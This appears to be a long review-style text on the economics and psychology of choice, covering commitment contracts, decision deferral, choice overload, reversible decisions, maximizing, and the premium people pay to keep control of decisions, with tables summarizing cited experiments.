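Outside the laboratory, people can lose a lot by committing themselves. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, let one class of students set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. Students could always hand work in early, so setting an early deadline only added the risk of a penalty. Most still spread their deadlines over the term. The class got lower grades on average than another class whose deadlines the teacher had spaced evenly. The two classes may have differed in other ways, but in a second experiment, which assigned people to deadline conditions at random, those who set their own deadlines again did worse than those with evenly spaced ones, though better than those with a single final deadline.

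Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that paid ordinary interest but locked their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered Filipino smokers an account that paid no interest. After six months the smokers took a urine test, and those who failed lost their deposit to charity. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, let cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai choose between a guaranteed payment and one that depended on arriving sober. In *Healthier by Precommitment*, households that already had a 25% discount on healthy groceries could agree to lose it in any month when their healthy purchases did not rise by 5 percentage points.

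| Commitment | What a person could lose | Accepted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings | access to the money | 28% | in a year, balances of those offered it grew 81 percentage points more than the control group's |
| Smoking deposit | the whole deposit | 11% | those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test |
| Pay for sobriety | part of a day's payment | 31–55% | drivers drank less in the daytime and saved about 50% more |
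| Grocery discount | a month's discount | 36% | healthy purchases rose by 3.5 percentage points among those who accepted |

The range for Schilbach's drivers comes from *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019), which collected 33 studies of how many people accept commitment contracts. In these studies, fewer people accepted when they had to risk their own money. When the experimenter provided the money, an average of 44% accepted contracts with a penalty.

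Most of these contracts cost nothing to someone who is certain to succeed, so accepting one doesn't show that a person would pay for it. Schilbach offered some drivers a guaranteed payment so large that choosing the sobriety contract instead meant giving up about a tenth of a day's income, even if they stayed sober. Roughly a third still chose the contract. But in a laboratory experiment by Augenblick and colleagues (2015), which Carrera and colleagues cite, far fewer people wanted to restrict their choices once doing so had even a small price.

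A commitment can also be too weak to work. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) describes a savings account in the Philippines for which customers chose their own payment plan and their own penalty for missing it. Total savings went up substantially, but 55% of the customers defaulted and lost money, like the pigeons that took the small reward and were punished. John suggests that the customers' penalties were too small to change their behavior.

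Other people turn down commitments that would help them. McIntosh, Meza and colleagues (2023), in *The controlled choice design and private paternalism in pawnshop borrowing*, studied almost 5,000 customers of a Mexico City pawnbroker who borrowed against gold jewelry. The usual contract let them repay at any time within about three months, and 44% of the borrowers defaulted and lost their jewelry. The commitment contract required three monthly payments and charged a 2% fee on late payments. Only 11% of borrowers given the choice took it. When the researchers assigned it to everyone in another group, borrowing costs fell by 22% and defaults by 6.6 percentage points.

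McIntosh and colleagues estimate that the borrowers who would have refused the contract gained from it too. This assumes the contract works equally well whether people choose it or have it imposed on them. Optimism probably explains many of the refusals, since 72% said in a survey taken when they borrowed that they were certain to repay.

In Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2014), *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, demand for commitment was also a poor indicator of who needed it. About half of the customers of two grocery delivery programs agreed to bind themselves to the food they had ordered in advance. Those whose advance and immediate choices differed most were less likely to agree.

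In *When choice matters*, Favara, Mihaylova and Sánchez (2026) asked participants in Peru to pick a snack for the next day, when they would be hungry after a blood test. Participants could make this choice binding or choose again then, and 68.5% made it binding. Some of them bound themselves to an unhealthy snack, which is hard to explain as protection from temptation. They may just have wanted to get the decision over with.

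The researchers overrode some participants' wishes and made them choose on the day. People who had committed to a healthy snack then chose healthy food less often, and people who had committed to an unhealthy one chose healthy food more often. Favara and colleagues conclude that commitment needs careful targeting. But people who waver between snacks would produce shifts in the same directions, because someone who has picked a healthy snack can only change to an unhealthy one, and vice versa.

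### Contracts to exercise more, and less

When people accept a contract to exercise more, researchers often infer that they know they lack self-control. Carrera and colleagues tested this inference with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional option could never pay more, yet 64% chose it when the threshold was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

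The researchers also offered members a contract that paid $80 only if they stayed below the same threshold, and between 27% and 34% accepted. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the one to go less at the same threshold, though nobody can sensibly want to commit to both at least 12 visits and at most 11. People who accepted one kind of contract were more likely than others to accept the other kind.

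Careless reading explains little of this. When the researchers excluded people who failed checks of attention or understanding, acceptance of the contracts to go less fell only from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to go often also rated their chances as better under the contract to go more and worse under the contract to go less, so they understood the difference. Members who expected to exceed the limit by several visits were nearly as likely as others to accept it, so some of those who accepted would have had to go less than they expected.

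Carrera and colleagues suggest that people have trouble judging what such a contract is worth, and that some like to say yes to an offer or feel that they should. Errors of this kind inflate demand for anything that few people want. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice one time in ten, 14% will accept it. If the errors are large enough, people may even pay for a contract they don't want, so the drivers who gave up a tenth of a day's income may not have wanted one either. Only 17 of the 33 studies the researchers collected mentioned possible confounds of this sort.

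They also found a better way to measure whether people want to change their behavior. A member who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, she must value the incentive to go more often. Members did pay more on average, which implies they would pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each extra visit. So members did want to exercise more, but this had almost no relation to whether they accepted a contract.

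Without any incentive, members expected to make 11.5 visits in four weeks but made 7.2. When the researchers showed some members their past attendance and told them that people tend to overestimate how often they will go, those members became willing to pay more for an incentive to go but 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract to go more often. This makes sense, because someone who knows she may skip the gym has more reason to fear losing $80.

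Members assigned to the 12-visit contract did go about four more times, but the increase was no larger among those who had wanted the contract. Of those who accepted a contract to go more, 35% missed their target. Using a model of the members' choices, the researchers estimate that those who accepted lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average. They caution that other contracts, and commitments in other parts of life, may do better.

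This criticism applies less to Toussaert's results, because her participants ranked the arrangements in a way that matched their later behavior. But Carrera and colleagues point out that in a later experiment of hers, only a third of participants made choices fully consistent with any theory of self-control. Acceptance rates in field trials probably reflect a mixture of real demand for commitment, mistakes and politeness, and few of the trials show how much each contributes.

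### When an option is worth less than nothing

A person can consistently pay to remove one option and pay to keep another. Suppose she is deciding whether to sign up for an exercise class she won't be allowed to miss. On one day in ten she will be ill, and staying at home will be worth 30 to her. On four days in ten she will only be tired, and will stay at home if she can, though she judges in advance that this will leave her 10 worse off. On the remaining days she will go anyway. The option of staying at home is worth an average of 3 − 4 = −1 a day, so she should pay up to 1 a day to remove it. If she will instead be ill on two days in ten, the option is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and she should pay to keep it.

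This is the option value calculation without the assumption that she will use the option only when her earlier self would approve. It also explains why a well-informed person may refuse a commitment. Carrera and colleagues give the example of a person who expects to undervalue future benefits by a fifth or less when the time comes to act. If the drawbacks of acting outweigh the benefit at least 20% of the time, she should want no commitment at all, because flexibility is worth more to her than protection.

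Hayes's pigeons avoided an option that they no longer used, whereas Catania's had moved toward the yellow key even though they almost never used it. If pigeons simply liked having more options, both groups should have preferred the choice. The unused option was a slower source of food in Catania's experiment, but in Hayes's it was a quicker source that the pigeons had to pass up. Any taste for choice in pigeons therefore depends on which options the choice contains.

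## From 1992: people pay to postpone a decision

In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam at the end of a tiring term. A five-day Christmas holiday in Hawaii was on sale at an exceptionally low price. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open until the day after tomorrow. Some students were to imagine that they had passed the exam, others that they had failed, and the rest that they would get their result the day after tomorrow.

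| What the student knew | Bought | Turned it down | Paid $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result still to come | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew their result bought the holiday, whichever result it was, while most of those who didn't know paid to wait. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir treat this as a violation of the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle". Under this principle, a person who would choose something if she knew an event had happened, and also if she knew it had not, should choose it when she doesn't know.

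The $5 fee buys the right to decide after seeing the exam result, which the student gets for free either way. A student who would go to Hawaii only if she had passed has a good reason to pay it. If she would go regardless of the result, the option value is zero, and she overpays by the full $5 unless she wants the two days for something else.

The table can't show how many students were of each kind, because each student answered only one version. As few as 11% might have wanted the holiday after either result, and the rest only as a celebration or only as a consolation. Tversky and Shafir therefore put both versions to another 123 students, and two thirds gave the same answer to each. This suggests that the result would change the choice of only about a third of students, but 61% paid to wait for it.

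Even this comparison may overstate how wasteful the students were. About 30% paid the fee when they already knew their result, so they must have wanted time for some other reason, such as checking their bank balance. Suppose that everyone with a use for the result paid, and that 30% of the others paid for other reasons. Then 53% would have paid, leaving 8 percentage points unexplained. This estimate is generous to the students, since some with a use for the result would have thought it not worth $5.

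### Why wait for a result that changes nothing?

Tversky and Shafir thought the students lacked a reason to take the holiday. A student who has passed can treat it as a reward, and one who has failed can treat it as a chance to recover. A student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet, and people are often reluctant to think through each outcome in turn. As evidence, Tversky and Shafir found that people followed Savage's principle once they realized what they would want in each case.

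*A Quantum-Conceptual Explanation of Violations of Expected Utility in Economics* (2010) reports a rival explanation, in which the $5 option gives students an irrelevant goal. The option mentions finding out about the exam, which may suggest that the result should matter. The paper also proposes that the trip appeals only to people who know how they did. But a student who bought the trip immediately would still know her result before leaving for Hawaii.

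Curiosity can't explain the fee either, because the students would get their exam result on the same day whether or not they paid. People do pay to get news early even when they can't use it. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, participants gave up an average of 2.87% of their available winnings to learn a lottery's outcome early, and did so less often as the price rose.

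Ziano and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with 890 people online, along with a second problem from the original paper. In that problem, people had just played a gamble and could play it again. In 1992, most accepted whether they knew they had won or knew they had lost the first round, but most refused if they didn't know. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect in the problem with the fee was 0.22 in 1992 and 0.30 in 2021, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible effect). In the gamble it fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the new data were compatible with no effect.

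The effect replicated only where people could put off deciding, which the gamble did not allow. If people simply lack a reason to act until they know what has happened, the effect should have appeared in the gamble too. This suggests that people find the offer to wait attractive in itself, though one replication is weak evidence for that.

### Torn between two good products

Choice deferral means putting off a decision even though an acceptable option is available. Tversky and Shafir's other paper of that year, *Choice Under Conflict*, proposed that people defer more when they have good reasons to choose different options. In one problem, a shop offered a popular Sony CD player for $99 in a one-day sale, and 34% of people said they would wait to learn more rather than buy it. When the shop also offered a better Aiwa player at a bargain price of $169, 46% said they would wait. When the second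 player was an inferior one at its regular price, only 24% said they would wait.

This is odd, because a person who would have bought the Sony can still buy it when the Aiwa is beside it. If she always takes the best option, adding a second bargain cannot make her less likely to buy something. The same thing happened with real goods. Tversky and Shafir gave people $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and then offered to swap the money for a metal pen. A quarter kept the money. When people could choose either the metal pen or two plastic ones, 53% kept the money.

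Tversky and Shafir proposed that people put off a choice to avoid a difficult trade-off, such as price against quality. Dhar tested this in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997) by varying the number of trade-offs. He gave 190 marketing students descriptions of products on special sale. Some students saw one attractive product. Others saw it next to a clearly inferior product, or next to an equally attractive one that differed in two or four features. The table gives the percentage who would buy something.

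| Product | One attractive product | Plus an equal, two features differ | Plus an equal, four features differ | Plus an inferior one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf speakers | 62 | 52 | 50 | 69 |
| Answering machine | 58 | 42 | 45 | 77 |
| Laptop computer | 58 | 50 | 52 | 70 |
| Electric shaver | 58 | 44 | 48 | 74 |

Adding a second attractive product lowered purchases by about 11 percentage points on average. It hardly mattered whether the products differed on two features or four, although four trade-offs should be harder to make. Students bought more when an inferior product was added, even though it made their trade-offs no easier. Dhar concluded that people defer a decision when no option stands out as the best.

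Students who saw two bargains might also have inferred that bargains were common and that it was worth looking further. In his next study, Dhar first showed all 300 participants the same list of five products, so that they would learn nothing new about the market from the later choice. Adding a second attractive product still raised deferral by 12 points. He then asked 30 students to think aloud. Those who deferred between two equal products averaged 2.6 thoughts in favour of one and 2.4 in favour of the other, while those who chose averaged 2.6 for the product they took and 1.4 for the other.

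His fourth study kept the products the same and changed only how people thought about them. Half of the participants first rated how much each feature made them want each product. This made the two products seem closer in appeal, and these participants deferred the choice 17 percentage points more often than people who had only read the descriptions.

### When close options justify waiting

Deferring a choice between two close options can be sensible if the person will learn something by waiting, but is otherwise pointless. Suppose a tenant is choosing between two flats, each equally likely to be worth 80 or 40 to her, independently of the other. If she signs for one today, she gets 60 on average. If she first finds out what both are worth, she gets 80 three times in four and 40 otherwise, an average of 70, so waiting is worth 10. Now suppose the second flat is instead worth either 50 or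 10. Signing for the better flat still gives her 60 on average, but finding out first gives her only 62.5, so waiting is worth 2.5. A sensible tenant who expects to learn the flats' values should therefore defer more when they are equally attractive, as Dhar's students did.

If no new information is coming, the same closeness between the options makes waiting pointless. Two products that remain tied after she has studied them are about equally good for her, so she loses almost nothing by picking the wrong one.

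Dhar's students could defer either to collect more information or to look for other products. Across the four products in his first study, about 13% wanted more information when there was one attractive product, and slightly fewer did when there were two. The share who wanted to look for other products rose from 28% to 43%. Someone torn between two laptops could learn more about them, but the additional students who deferred wanted to look elsewhere. This looks more like avoiding the comparison than trying to finish it, although finding a clearly better third laptop would also have made the decision easier.

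Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, went back to the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants. Some replications copied the original studies, and others tested the same idea in new ways. They averaged almost 670 people per study, while Dhar's first study had about 50 in each group. The results cast doubt on whether earlier findings, including those of Tversky and Shafir and of Dhar, can be reproduced. Evangelidis and colleagues do not rule out that conflict causes deferral, but they think more research is needed to find a reliable way of showing it.

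Their doubts about whether conflict increases deferral also apply to research that built on that effect. Five studies in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* found that people in a hurry deferred less, but only when the options were in conflict. The proposed explanation is that people short of time judge by simpler rules, which let them skip the trade-off. But if conflict doesn't reliably increase deferral, there may be little extra deferral for time pressure to reduce.

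The importance of a decision also affects deferral, and this effect doesn't depend on conflict. In seven experiments, *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* found that people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones. They did so when waiting gave them no extra flexibility, and even when it brought no material benefit and cost them money. The exception was when one alternative was clearly better than the rest. Important decisions usually deserve more time, so a habit of putting them off would help people most of the time and do slight harm otherwise. These findings are closer to the Hawaii fee than the CD player results are, because people gave up money to wait without any material benefit.

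### More jams, fewer buyers

If a second good option can put people off buying, two dozen might do so even more. In a study published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. When the table held 24 jams, 60% of passing customers stopped, and 3% of those who stopped bought jam. When it held 6, 40% stopped, and 30% of those bought jam. Psychologists use the term choice overload for cases where people faced with many options choose nothing or are less happy with what they choose.

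Later experiments did not support this as a general rule. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 of them in 2010 and found that the average effect of offering more options was almost zero. Collins points out in *Not the jam study again* that their review included attempts to repeat the jam study. One with jam in an upscale German supermarket found no effect, nor did others with chocolates or jelly beans. More options made people buy more in some experiments and less in others, so an average of zero could hide real effects in both directions.

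In 2015 Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman identified four conditions to explain why these experiments had different results. Overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the task is demanding (for instance, because time is short), when people don't know what they like, and when they intend to choose something rather than just browse. A shopper who already knows she wants apricot jam can ignore the other 23 jams. Dhar also attributed deferral to people's uncertainty about their own tastes, which is one of the better reasons to wait if the shopper can find out what she likes in the meantime.

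### Choices that people can take back

Some people choose at once but pay extra to be able to change their minds, for example by shopping where they can return things or taking out a mortgage that lets them switch. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) accept that this is often worth the money, because a buyer learns a lot about a car by driving it for a few days. But they suspect that people overlook a drawback. When people can't change an outcome, they find ways to like it. An owner who is stuck with a tiny sports car compares it to a space capsule, while one who can still return it keeps noticing how cramped it is.

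They tested this by giving Harvard students a free photography course. Each student printed two personally meaningful photographs, rated how much they preferred one to the other, then kept one and gave the other away. Some had several days in which to swap the prints. The experimenter told the rest that she was sending the other print to England right away, so they could not swap. A few days later, these students had grown fonder of the print they kept, compared with those who could still swap. Another group of students, asked to predict their feelings, did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference.

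Students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second study in which people learned only after picking an art poster whether they could exchange it during the following month. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster ranked it an average of 0.71 places higher among nine posters than they had before, while those who could exchange it hardly changed their ranking.

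Both results come from small samples, 25 students with photographs and 29 with posters, and both are close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The rankings were also a rough guide to what people wanted, since 12 of the 29 took home the poster they had ranked lower. In the photography study, Gilbert and Ebert also excluded the only student who swapped prints, which makes the comparison cleaner but removes the one person who used the option. Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster (2011) later found that reversible choices continued to take up people's working memory. This supports the idea that people keep weighing the alternatives, but it does not measure how much satisfaction they lose.

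When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster study to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges. This choice cost them no money, but on average they would have ended up liking their poster less. The students did not expect the option to affect how they felt, so they could not have weighed this loss of enjoyment against the option's benefits. Similarly, a customer who pays extra for the right to return a coat may also enjoy the coat less. Still, if the coat might turn out to be a serious mistake, the right to return it could easily be worth the extra money and the lost enjoyment.

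### People who want the best

Some people find it harder than others to stop looking. The economist Herbert Simon contrasted a person who searches for the best option with one who takes the first that is good enough. In 2002, Barry Schwartz and colleagues turned this distinction into a questionnaire of 13 statements, such as "I never settle for second best." People who strongly agree with them count as maximizers. In the team's surveys, maximizers were on average less happy and more prone to regret than other people.

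In the best-known study of the effects of maximizing, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed 548 students from 11 American universities as they looked for their first jobs. Students who scored high on maximizing found jobs with an average starting salary of $44,515, 20% more than the $37,085 average for those who scored low. But the high scorers were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search. Iyengar and colleagues attributed this partly to the high scorers' preoccupation with other jobs, including some that were never really open to them.

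Nobody assigned students to be maximizers, so maximizing may not have caused either result. The maximizers may have cared more about pay from the start and applied for jobs that paid more and pleased them less. People who score high on the questionnaire also tend to be less happy in general, so they might have been less satisfied in any job. If maximizing did cause both results, the maximizers gave up some contentment for an extra $7,430 a year, which many people would consider a fair trade.

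Sparks, Ehrlinger and Eibach (2012) offered an explanation similar to Gilbert and Ebert's. In their studies, maximizers more strongly preferred decisions they could revise and were less inclined to talk themselves into liking what they had chosen. On this view, a maximizer is less satisfied because she never quite treats a decision as final, even when the alternatives are no longer available.

However, the questionnaire may not measure a single trait. Nenkov and colleagues (2008) found that its statements fall into three groups: having high standards, searching through many alternatives, and finding it difficult to decide. A person can have any of these without the others. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a new questionnaire about wanting the best, and people who scored high on it were not noticeably unhappier. The unhappiness may therefore be linked to finding decisions difficult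 rather than to having high standards.

Some of the original statements also describe the behavior that researchers want to explain. One says that however satisfied a person is with her job, it is only right to look for a better one. Someone who agrees has already said that she keeps her options open, so it is hardly surprising if she also prefers reversible decisions.

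## From 2003: people pay to decide for themselves

Suppose a casino has two spinners, A and B, about equally attractive, and a third, C, with the same chance of winning as B but a smaller prize. A player can go straight to A, or go to a table where she will choose between B and C. She has no reason to pick C, so it shouldn't matter to her whether C is paired with B or with A.

In *The lure of choice*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003, Bown, Read and Summers (2002) found that people were more likely to choose an item when it came as part of a pair than when it stood alone. The tasks involved night clubs, savings accounts and casino spinners, according to Savage (2024) in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon*. People tended to choose the pair even when the added item was plainly worse. Bown (2006), in a thesis also called *The lure of choice*, extended the work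 to ten experiments with 2,426 participants.

In another task, participants picked one of four doors, as in the Monty Hall problem, and could then keep it or switch to one of the two others still closed. They switched more often when they could decide to switch first and pick the new door afterwards. If the host knowingly opens an empty door, keeping the first door wins a quarter of the time and switching wins three eighths of the time, so here the prospect of a further choice led people to a better decision.

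These experiments show a preference for having a choice but don't measure how much people would pay for it. Grüner and Rohde (2022) point out in *The Value of Choice* that the casino bets were hypothetical. An inferior item can also make the one beside it look better, much as an inferior product made Dhar's students more willing to buy. According to Savage, nobody had directly replicated the study by early 2024, although two researchers planned to do so with about 1,000 people.

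### Telling control from confidence

The control premium is the expected earnings a person gives up to decide for herself. It is easy to confuse with overconfidence, because someone who overrates her own judgment will also keep decisions she ought to hand over. But she does not think she is giving anything up, so an experimenter can tell the two apart only by finding out what she believes.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, given their stated beliefs. They did so in 64.9%, and on average were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

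Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describe the procedure in an earlier draft. Each participant previewed ten logic puzzles that she would later try to solve and ten that her partner would try. After looking at each one for 15 seconds, she estimated the chance that its solver would get it right. She learned about the bets only after making these estimates. In each bet, she chose between $20 if she solved one of her puzzles and $20 if her partner solved one of his. The screen showed her two estimates but not the puzzles, so she could not change her mind about the odds.

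Participants also had a reason to estimate honestly. For some of them, the computer later drew a random percentage and compared it with one of their estimates. When the estimate was higher, the participant won $20 if the solver got that puzzle right. Otherwise, she got a lottery that paid $20 with the drawn probability. If she thought her chance was 60% but said 80%, a draw of 70% would leave her with the 60% chance from the puzzle instead of a 70% chance from the lottery.

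The draft gives these shares of bets that participants placed, or would have placed, on themselves:

| Basis for the bets | Bets on oneself |
|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, money only | 50% |
| Participants' stated beliefs, money only | 56.3% |
| Actual bets, with the stated beliefs on the screen | 59.9% |
| Actual bets by 22 others, who saw the puzzles and stated no beliefs | 64.9% |

Overconfidence explains the rise from 50% to 56.3%, and the control premium explains the further rise to 59.9%. Careless betting cannot explain the second rise, because it would have pulled the share back toward 50%. The last row shows a wider gap, but it compares one group's bets with another group's beliefs. If the published 64.9% comes from the same 22 people, that comparison is valid only if they were about as confident as everyone else.

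Participants took the price into account. When their two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 12 points more often than money alone would justify. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they nearly always took the better bet. People who value control should behave this way, even if they value it only a little.

The range of 8% to 15% comes from two ways of estimating each person's limit. Suppose a participant bets on herself at equal odds but on her partner when she is 20 points behind. One method puts her limit halfway, at 10 points, or $2 of the $20 prize. The stricter method puts it at zero because she never gave up any expected money. By the stricter method, 18 of the 69 participants with consistent bets paid for control, 6 paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither, so the average premium describes few of the people in the experiment.

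Participants also knew less about their partners than about themselves, and many people dislike bets with unclear odds. The researchers gave some participants more information, including the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many people had solved the same puzzle before. In the best-informed group, the gap between actual and money-maximizing bets fell almost to zero (0.4 points), but the average premium per person was the highest of the three groups. Owens and colleagues attribute the small gap to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners against the odds. Each group had only about 30 people, so unclear odds may still have played a part.

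### The price of a decision right

A manager who delegates usually gives up more than a bet on her own skill. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured what this right to decide is worth. Their participants played a principal, who owns a project, and an agent, who might run it for her but would prefer to run it differently. Whoever was in charge chose the version of the project and how much effort to put in. More effort made success likelier but cost more. The measurement had three steps:

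1. The principal decided what she would do if she stayed in charge.
2. Without knowing how hard the agent would work, she stated the least effort she would accept from him. If he met it, he took charge, and if not, she did.
3. Later, she put a cash value on two lotteries. One had the payoffs and odds of her own plan, and the other had those of handing over to an agent who only just met her minimum.

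A principal who sets the minimum too high misses delegations she would have liked, and one who sets it too low may have to accept delegations she dislikes. She does best to name the effort at which she no longer minds who is in charge. At that point,

value of the control lottery + value of deciding = value of the delegation lottery.

Suppose a participant's own plan would give her an even chance of 200 or 100, and she will delegate only if the agent's effort raises the chance of 200 to at least 70%. Later, when she values the two lotteries with no decision to make about delegating, she puts the first at 140 and the second at 162. She was therefore willing to delegate only for a lottery worth 22 more to her than her own, which implies that she valued making the decision herself at 22.

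Because the same person values both lotteries, her caution about risk affects both valuations. Her confidence in the agent doesn't matter either, since the minimum fixes how hard he works. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the decision right beyond its practical benefit. On average, principals gave up more than 16% of what their own plan was worth to them. They gave up more when the stakes were higher, so they were not just paying a small fixed sum to enjoy taking part.

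However, a principal who keeps the right to decide also controls what happens to the agent. Freundt and colleagues distinguish this control over another person from wanting to make one's own choices.

### Turning down good advisors

In a study by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, participants could guess which of two shapes would pay £10 or delegate the guess to an advisor, which they knew was only an algorithm. The advisors' success rates varied from 0% to 100% and their fees from nothing to £10. The researchers set the fees so that participants should have delegated half of the decisions, but participants delegated only 29%. They gave up about £2.50 to guess for themselves.

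Participants mistakenly kept the decision 47% of the time when the advisor was worth hiring, but mistakenly delegated only 5% of the time when it was not. These errors cost them an average of 71p per decision compared with the best possible choices. The true cost was slightly higher because the researchers subtracted the advisor's fee every time, whereas participants paid it only when the advisor was right.

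In another part of the experiment, choosing the wrong shape lost £10 and choosing the right one lost nothing. Participants again delegated 29% of the time, even though people might be expected to hand over such decisions to avoid blaming themselves for a loss. After the correction for overconfidence, the estimated premium was £3.53, not reliably different from the premium for gains. The estimate for losses is rougher. Individual results varied so much that some participants' estimated limits must have been better than a loss of zero, so they would apparently have refused even a free advisor that was always right.

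Participants' estimates of how well they delegated were accurate on average but less reliable individually. People who delegated better tended to give higher estimates, but the correlations were weak (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains), so many participants probably had only a rough idea of what control was costing them.

### Choosing between two things one likes equally

All these methods calculate the practical value of deciding and subtract it. Freundt and colleagues instead designed a choice with no practical value. If a person likes two options equally, nobody can choose badly for her, so making the choice herself has no practical benefit.

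They first found two lotteries that each participant liked about equally. Lottery A had fixed terms, with a 75% chance of paying 1,600 points and a 25% chance of paying 600. Lottery B paid 600 points or a larger prize with equal chance, and the computer adjusted the larger prize over ten choices. Suppose a participant chooses A when B's larger prize is 2,240 points and B when it is 2,260. She should like them about equally when it is 2,250. B then pays 75 points more than A on average, just enough to make up for its greater risk.

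The researchers then offered her this pair of lotteries. At a series of prices, she could pay to choose between them herself or let an anonymous participant choose. That participant received a fixed payment and so had no stake in the result. Some prices were negative, meaning she would get a bonus for choosing. Someone who would turn down a bonus to delegate is averse to choosing.

| Who would choose instead | Participants | Would pay to choose | Would pay nothing either way | Would pay to delegate | Average price, in points |
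|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger, online | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 |
| Another student, in a laboratory | 123 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 |
| A coin toss, online | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 |

In the main experiment, people would pay an average of 5% of the lotteries' expected payout to choose for themselves. Those who valued choosing would pay 14%, while those who disliked it would pay 9% to avoid it. The median was only 12 points, under 1% of the expected payout, so a minority with strong feelings had a large effect on the average.

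The 67 points were worth less than 7p, so people might have paid to choose just to make the survey less dull. The laboratory version used higher stakes, and students still paid about 22 Swiss centimes on average, though the median student paid nothing.

The result depends on participants liking the two lotteries equally. About half made highly consistent choices in the first step, which let the researchers find the balancing prize precisely. These participants would pay 5.6%, slightly more than average, although any remaining advantage of one lottery over the other was worth less than 1%. The balancing prize also depended little on assumptions about how people value risk. When the researchers recalculated it under two other theories, it changed by at most 10 points for more than 95% of reasonably consistent participants (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026, *Online Appendix*).

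Freundt and colleagues also report that people who kept the choice picked A and B about equally often. This is limited evidence that each person found the two equally attractive, because the split would also be even if half of them slightly preferred A and the other half B. The researchers excluded another 370 people, about a fifth of those who finished, mostly because they picked the same lottery whatever it paid, which made it impossible to find two options they found equally attractive.

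The method does not rule out one practical motive for paying to choose. In the first step, participants always picked the lotteries themselves, so someone who believes that a lottery is more likely to pay out if she picks it could like A and B equally and still pay to pick. She would be acting on a mistaken belief about her chances rather than a taste for choice. But people who felt more in control of their lives, or more capable, did not pay noticeably more to choose, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

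### People who would rather not choose

The minority who pay to delegate have counterparts in other experiments. In a 2020 study by Le Lec and Tarroux, which Grüner and Rohde describe, people named prices for sets of media websites, knowing they might have to buy a set and then choose one site from it. On average, they valued a set less than its best site alone, and only 25% to 30% placed a positive value on having more to choose from. Sakagami and Makise's pigeons had similarly undervalued menus.

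Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people might fear choosing badly later or use a shortcut to judge large sets. Grüner and Rohde add that people might have lowered their price for a set to show that they disapproved of a site in it.

Their own experiment avoided most of these problems by using three lotteries on a single occasion. The 3,984 participants came from a panel representing the German population, and 750 of them received the money their lottery paid. Some chose directly among the three lotteries. Others first chose between one lottery and the remaining two as a pair, and those who took the pair then chose from it. If people cared only about the lotteries, splitting the choice into steps would not change what they chose. But a lottery attracted 38% of participants when it was offered alone against a pair, and 24% when it was the first of three offered together.

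This is the reverse of what Bown and colleagues found. The difference was almost as large when Grüner and Rohde left out the fastest quarter of participants, so haste alone doesn't explain it. A better explanation may be that the second choice was harder. Bown's participants only had to reject an obviously inferior item, while the German participants had to weigh a higher average payment against a greater risk. On average, the German participants valued the extra choice negatively, though the researchers estimate that about 41% valued it positively.

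These results do not clearly conflict with those of Freundt and colleagues. The Germans who took the single lottery still decided for themselves, in one step instead of two. If Freundt's participants had given up the decision, a stranger would have made it. A person can dislike making extra decisions and still object to someone else deciding for her. Le Lec and Tarroux drew the same distinction, noting that their participants did not want larger sets of options but might still have minded another person interfering with their choice.

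### What the premium might be buying

Distrust of the other person explains little of why people kept decisions for themselves in the better-controlled experiments. Freundt's participants liked the two lotteries equally, so they had nothing to fear from a stranger choosing between them, and those who trusted other people more did not pay less to choose. Bartling's principals valued the decision right more when the agent's interests were closer to their own. If they had kept control out of distrust, closer interests should have made them more willing to delegate.

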